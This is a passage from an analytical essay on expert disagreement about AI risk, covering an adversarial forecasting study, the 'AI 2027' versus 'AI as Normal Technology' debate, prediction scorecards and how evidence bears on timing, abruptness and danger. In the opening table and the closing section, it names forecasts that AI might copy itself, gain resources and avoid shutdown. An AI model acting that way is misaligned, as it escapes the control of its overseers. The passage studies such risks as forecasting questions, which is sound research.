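| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | −5.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% | +10.33% |
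| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | −0.57% |
| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 0.06% / 0% | −1.43% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 0.29% / 0% | +1.64% |
| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 0% / 0% | −0.09% |

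Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. Four of the five named alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah) had taken part in the 2021 conversations. But these questions still leave open what evidence would change the experts' minds.

Only the 100-fold fall in computing power tests abruptness directly. Christiano had allowed for an occasional innovation worth a tenfold increase in model size, so a hundredfold gain in one month would have been strong evidence against his view. The two groups gave the fall quite different probabilities, but the typical participant expected to learn almost nothing about danger from it.

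The growth question was worthless to the median person in each group. Many participants thought 4% growth would not be very surprising by historical standards, or saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk. Christiano's proposed test of 10% world growth could still be useful, because his threshold was much higher and he wanted to measure takeoff.

The rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants, much of the order among the skeptics' questions turned out to be noise. They also valued each question separately, so their results do not show how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

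People can disagree strongly about AI risk even when a single question would settle the matter. Suppose Anna is almost certain that AGI is coming and Ben is almost certain that it is not, but they agree on how dangerous it would be. If AGI arrived, they would no longer disagree about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that people who disagree strongly probably have no such question, because otherwise they would already disagree less, but the example shows that this does not follow. The groups in the study were not in Anna and Ben's position. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

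The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration changed to "limits" in the subtitle.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read forecasts published in April 2025 led to another search. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

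Larsen and Kapoor met with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini at a workshop in July 2025. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with both sides, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Both sides thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. No one on either side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They also agreed that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, with most people still in work and AI unable to discover new science independently.

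The two sides could agree on so much because both expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Before that point, automating one part of research leaves another part as the bottleneck, so progress speeds up only moderately. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI.

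*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the *AI 2027* side, says the main disagreement is about how AI will develop from here. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world data and experience to keep slowing progress.

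*AI 2027* describes continuous progress that accelerates sharply when AI takes over AI research, much like Christiano's crossover model. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change, but over a much longer period. Neither side holds Yudkowsky's view, so the 2021 dispute could remain open even if one side turned out to be right about the next decade.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the clearer answers. They said they were more likely to be wrong if AI became able to keep building better versions of itself, known as recursive self-improvement. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. People could still disagree about whether today's agents qualify, because they do many tasks well but sometimes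 fail at simple ones.

The *AI 2027* side gave no comparable early sign in the joint statement. It expected AI to become reliable on simple tasks, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, so continued failures in the late 2030s would count against its view. It also considered some benchmarks of AI research skills important evidence of how close automation was, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought high scores would be weak evidence about real jobs. One reader asked both sides what they could observe in the next two or three years that would most change their views. The statement said only that the two sides were working together on such measures.

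*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on the July workshop and explains why those measures are hard to find. Participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid automation of AI research and the other expecting progress to level off much earlier. Both groups could explain the same facts. For example, an employee at a leading company had used AI to create about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. Some observers would see this as the start of a self-improvement loop, and others as the use of an ordinary productivity tool, like a spreadsheet replacing paper.

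More data may therefore not settle the argument. If AI came to do 70% of the work in AI research, someone who expects progress to level off would point to the remaining 30%, and someone who expects a feedback loop would say that AI will soon do that too.

Toner and colleagues still want better indicators of general AI abilities, skill at AI research, and automation inside companies. Evidence from inside companies matters most for judging whether progress is abrupt, because a company could speed up its research in secret for months and then release a system far beyond anything the public had seen. Outsiders would see a jump even if the company's own records showed steady progress.

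### Scorecards that measure pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This calculation mixes timing with abruptness. At 65% of the original pace, everything in the scenario takes about one and a half times as long, including the takeoff. But results from 2025 are evidence about progress before AI automates research, and the takeoff might run at a different speed. Kokotajlo forecast timing and abruptness separately. He expected AI to fully automate coding in 2029, later than in the adjusted scenario, but thought the takeoff would then last only about one year instead of two.

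Even the score for pace depends on what the scorer compares. A reply on Second Thoughts explains that AI's speed-up of research scored badly mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of its starting size, and much less because it had grown more slowly than they expected. Revenue was ahead of their forecast.

Independent reviews have also been able to score few predictions about how abrupt AI progress will be. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known set of 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It marks his forecast of AGI by 2027 as open and his forecast of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as pending. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* has a category for claims that nobody can test yet.

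*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) used a format that could reveal more about jumps. In each of five fields, it named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it managed all five harder tasks, that would suggest an unexpectedly large advance, though the author would still have to check whether it came suddenly or built up over the year.

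### Timing, abruptness and danger

People can agree about when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree about how abruptly its effects will grow and how much harm it will do. The worried and skeptical groups in the 2023 project agreed fairly closely that very capable AI would arrive by 2100, but their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly and society would take time to adopt new technology.

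Even very fast economic growth would not clearly indicate more or less danger. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070, ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower their estimate, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

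The project's mathematics question shows how a fast result can be evidence about timing alone. The question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and its proof with the help of AI in November 2026 probably meets the condition. The skeptics had given this outcome twice the probability that the worried group did, so they earn one bit of credit.

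Suppose an observer thinks early and late arrival of advanced AI are equally likely, and that abrupt and gradual change are equally likely in either case. She gives such a proof by 2026 a 40% chance if advanced AI is coming early and a 10% chance if it is coming late, whether the change is abrupt or gradual. After the proof, her probability of early arrival rises from 50% to 80%, because 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8. Her probability of abrupt change stays at 50%.

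If she had instead believed that 60% of early arrivals and 40% of late ones would be abrupt, the proof would raise her probability of abrupt change to 56%. That increase comes entirely from her assumption that early arrival tends to be abrupt. To learn about abruptness from the mathematics itself, she would have to check whether earlier models had been solving steadily harder open problems or had failed at nearly all of them.

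The proof is also weak evidence about danger. The median worried participant had expected to put the risk at 20% if AI solved one of these problems by 2030 and at about 24% if it did not.

### Compared with 2021

The 2025 exchange ended much as the 2021 conversations had, with broad agreement about the next few years and deep disagreement about what would follow. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters had also often agreed about the near future of AI while giving very different chances of extinction. The experts expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, both years too late. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred.

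The 2023 project found some sharp disagreements about the near future. The worried group gave a 25% chance that evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, while the skeptics gave 1%. If evaluators reach that conclusion, the worried group will outscore the skeptics by 4.6 bits; otherwise, the skeptics will come out ahead by 0.4 bits. A positive finding would give the worried group a much larger lead than the one bit Yudkowsky gained from the olympiad, but it would raise the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe only to 1%.
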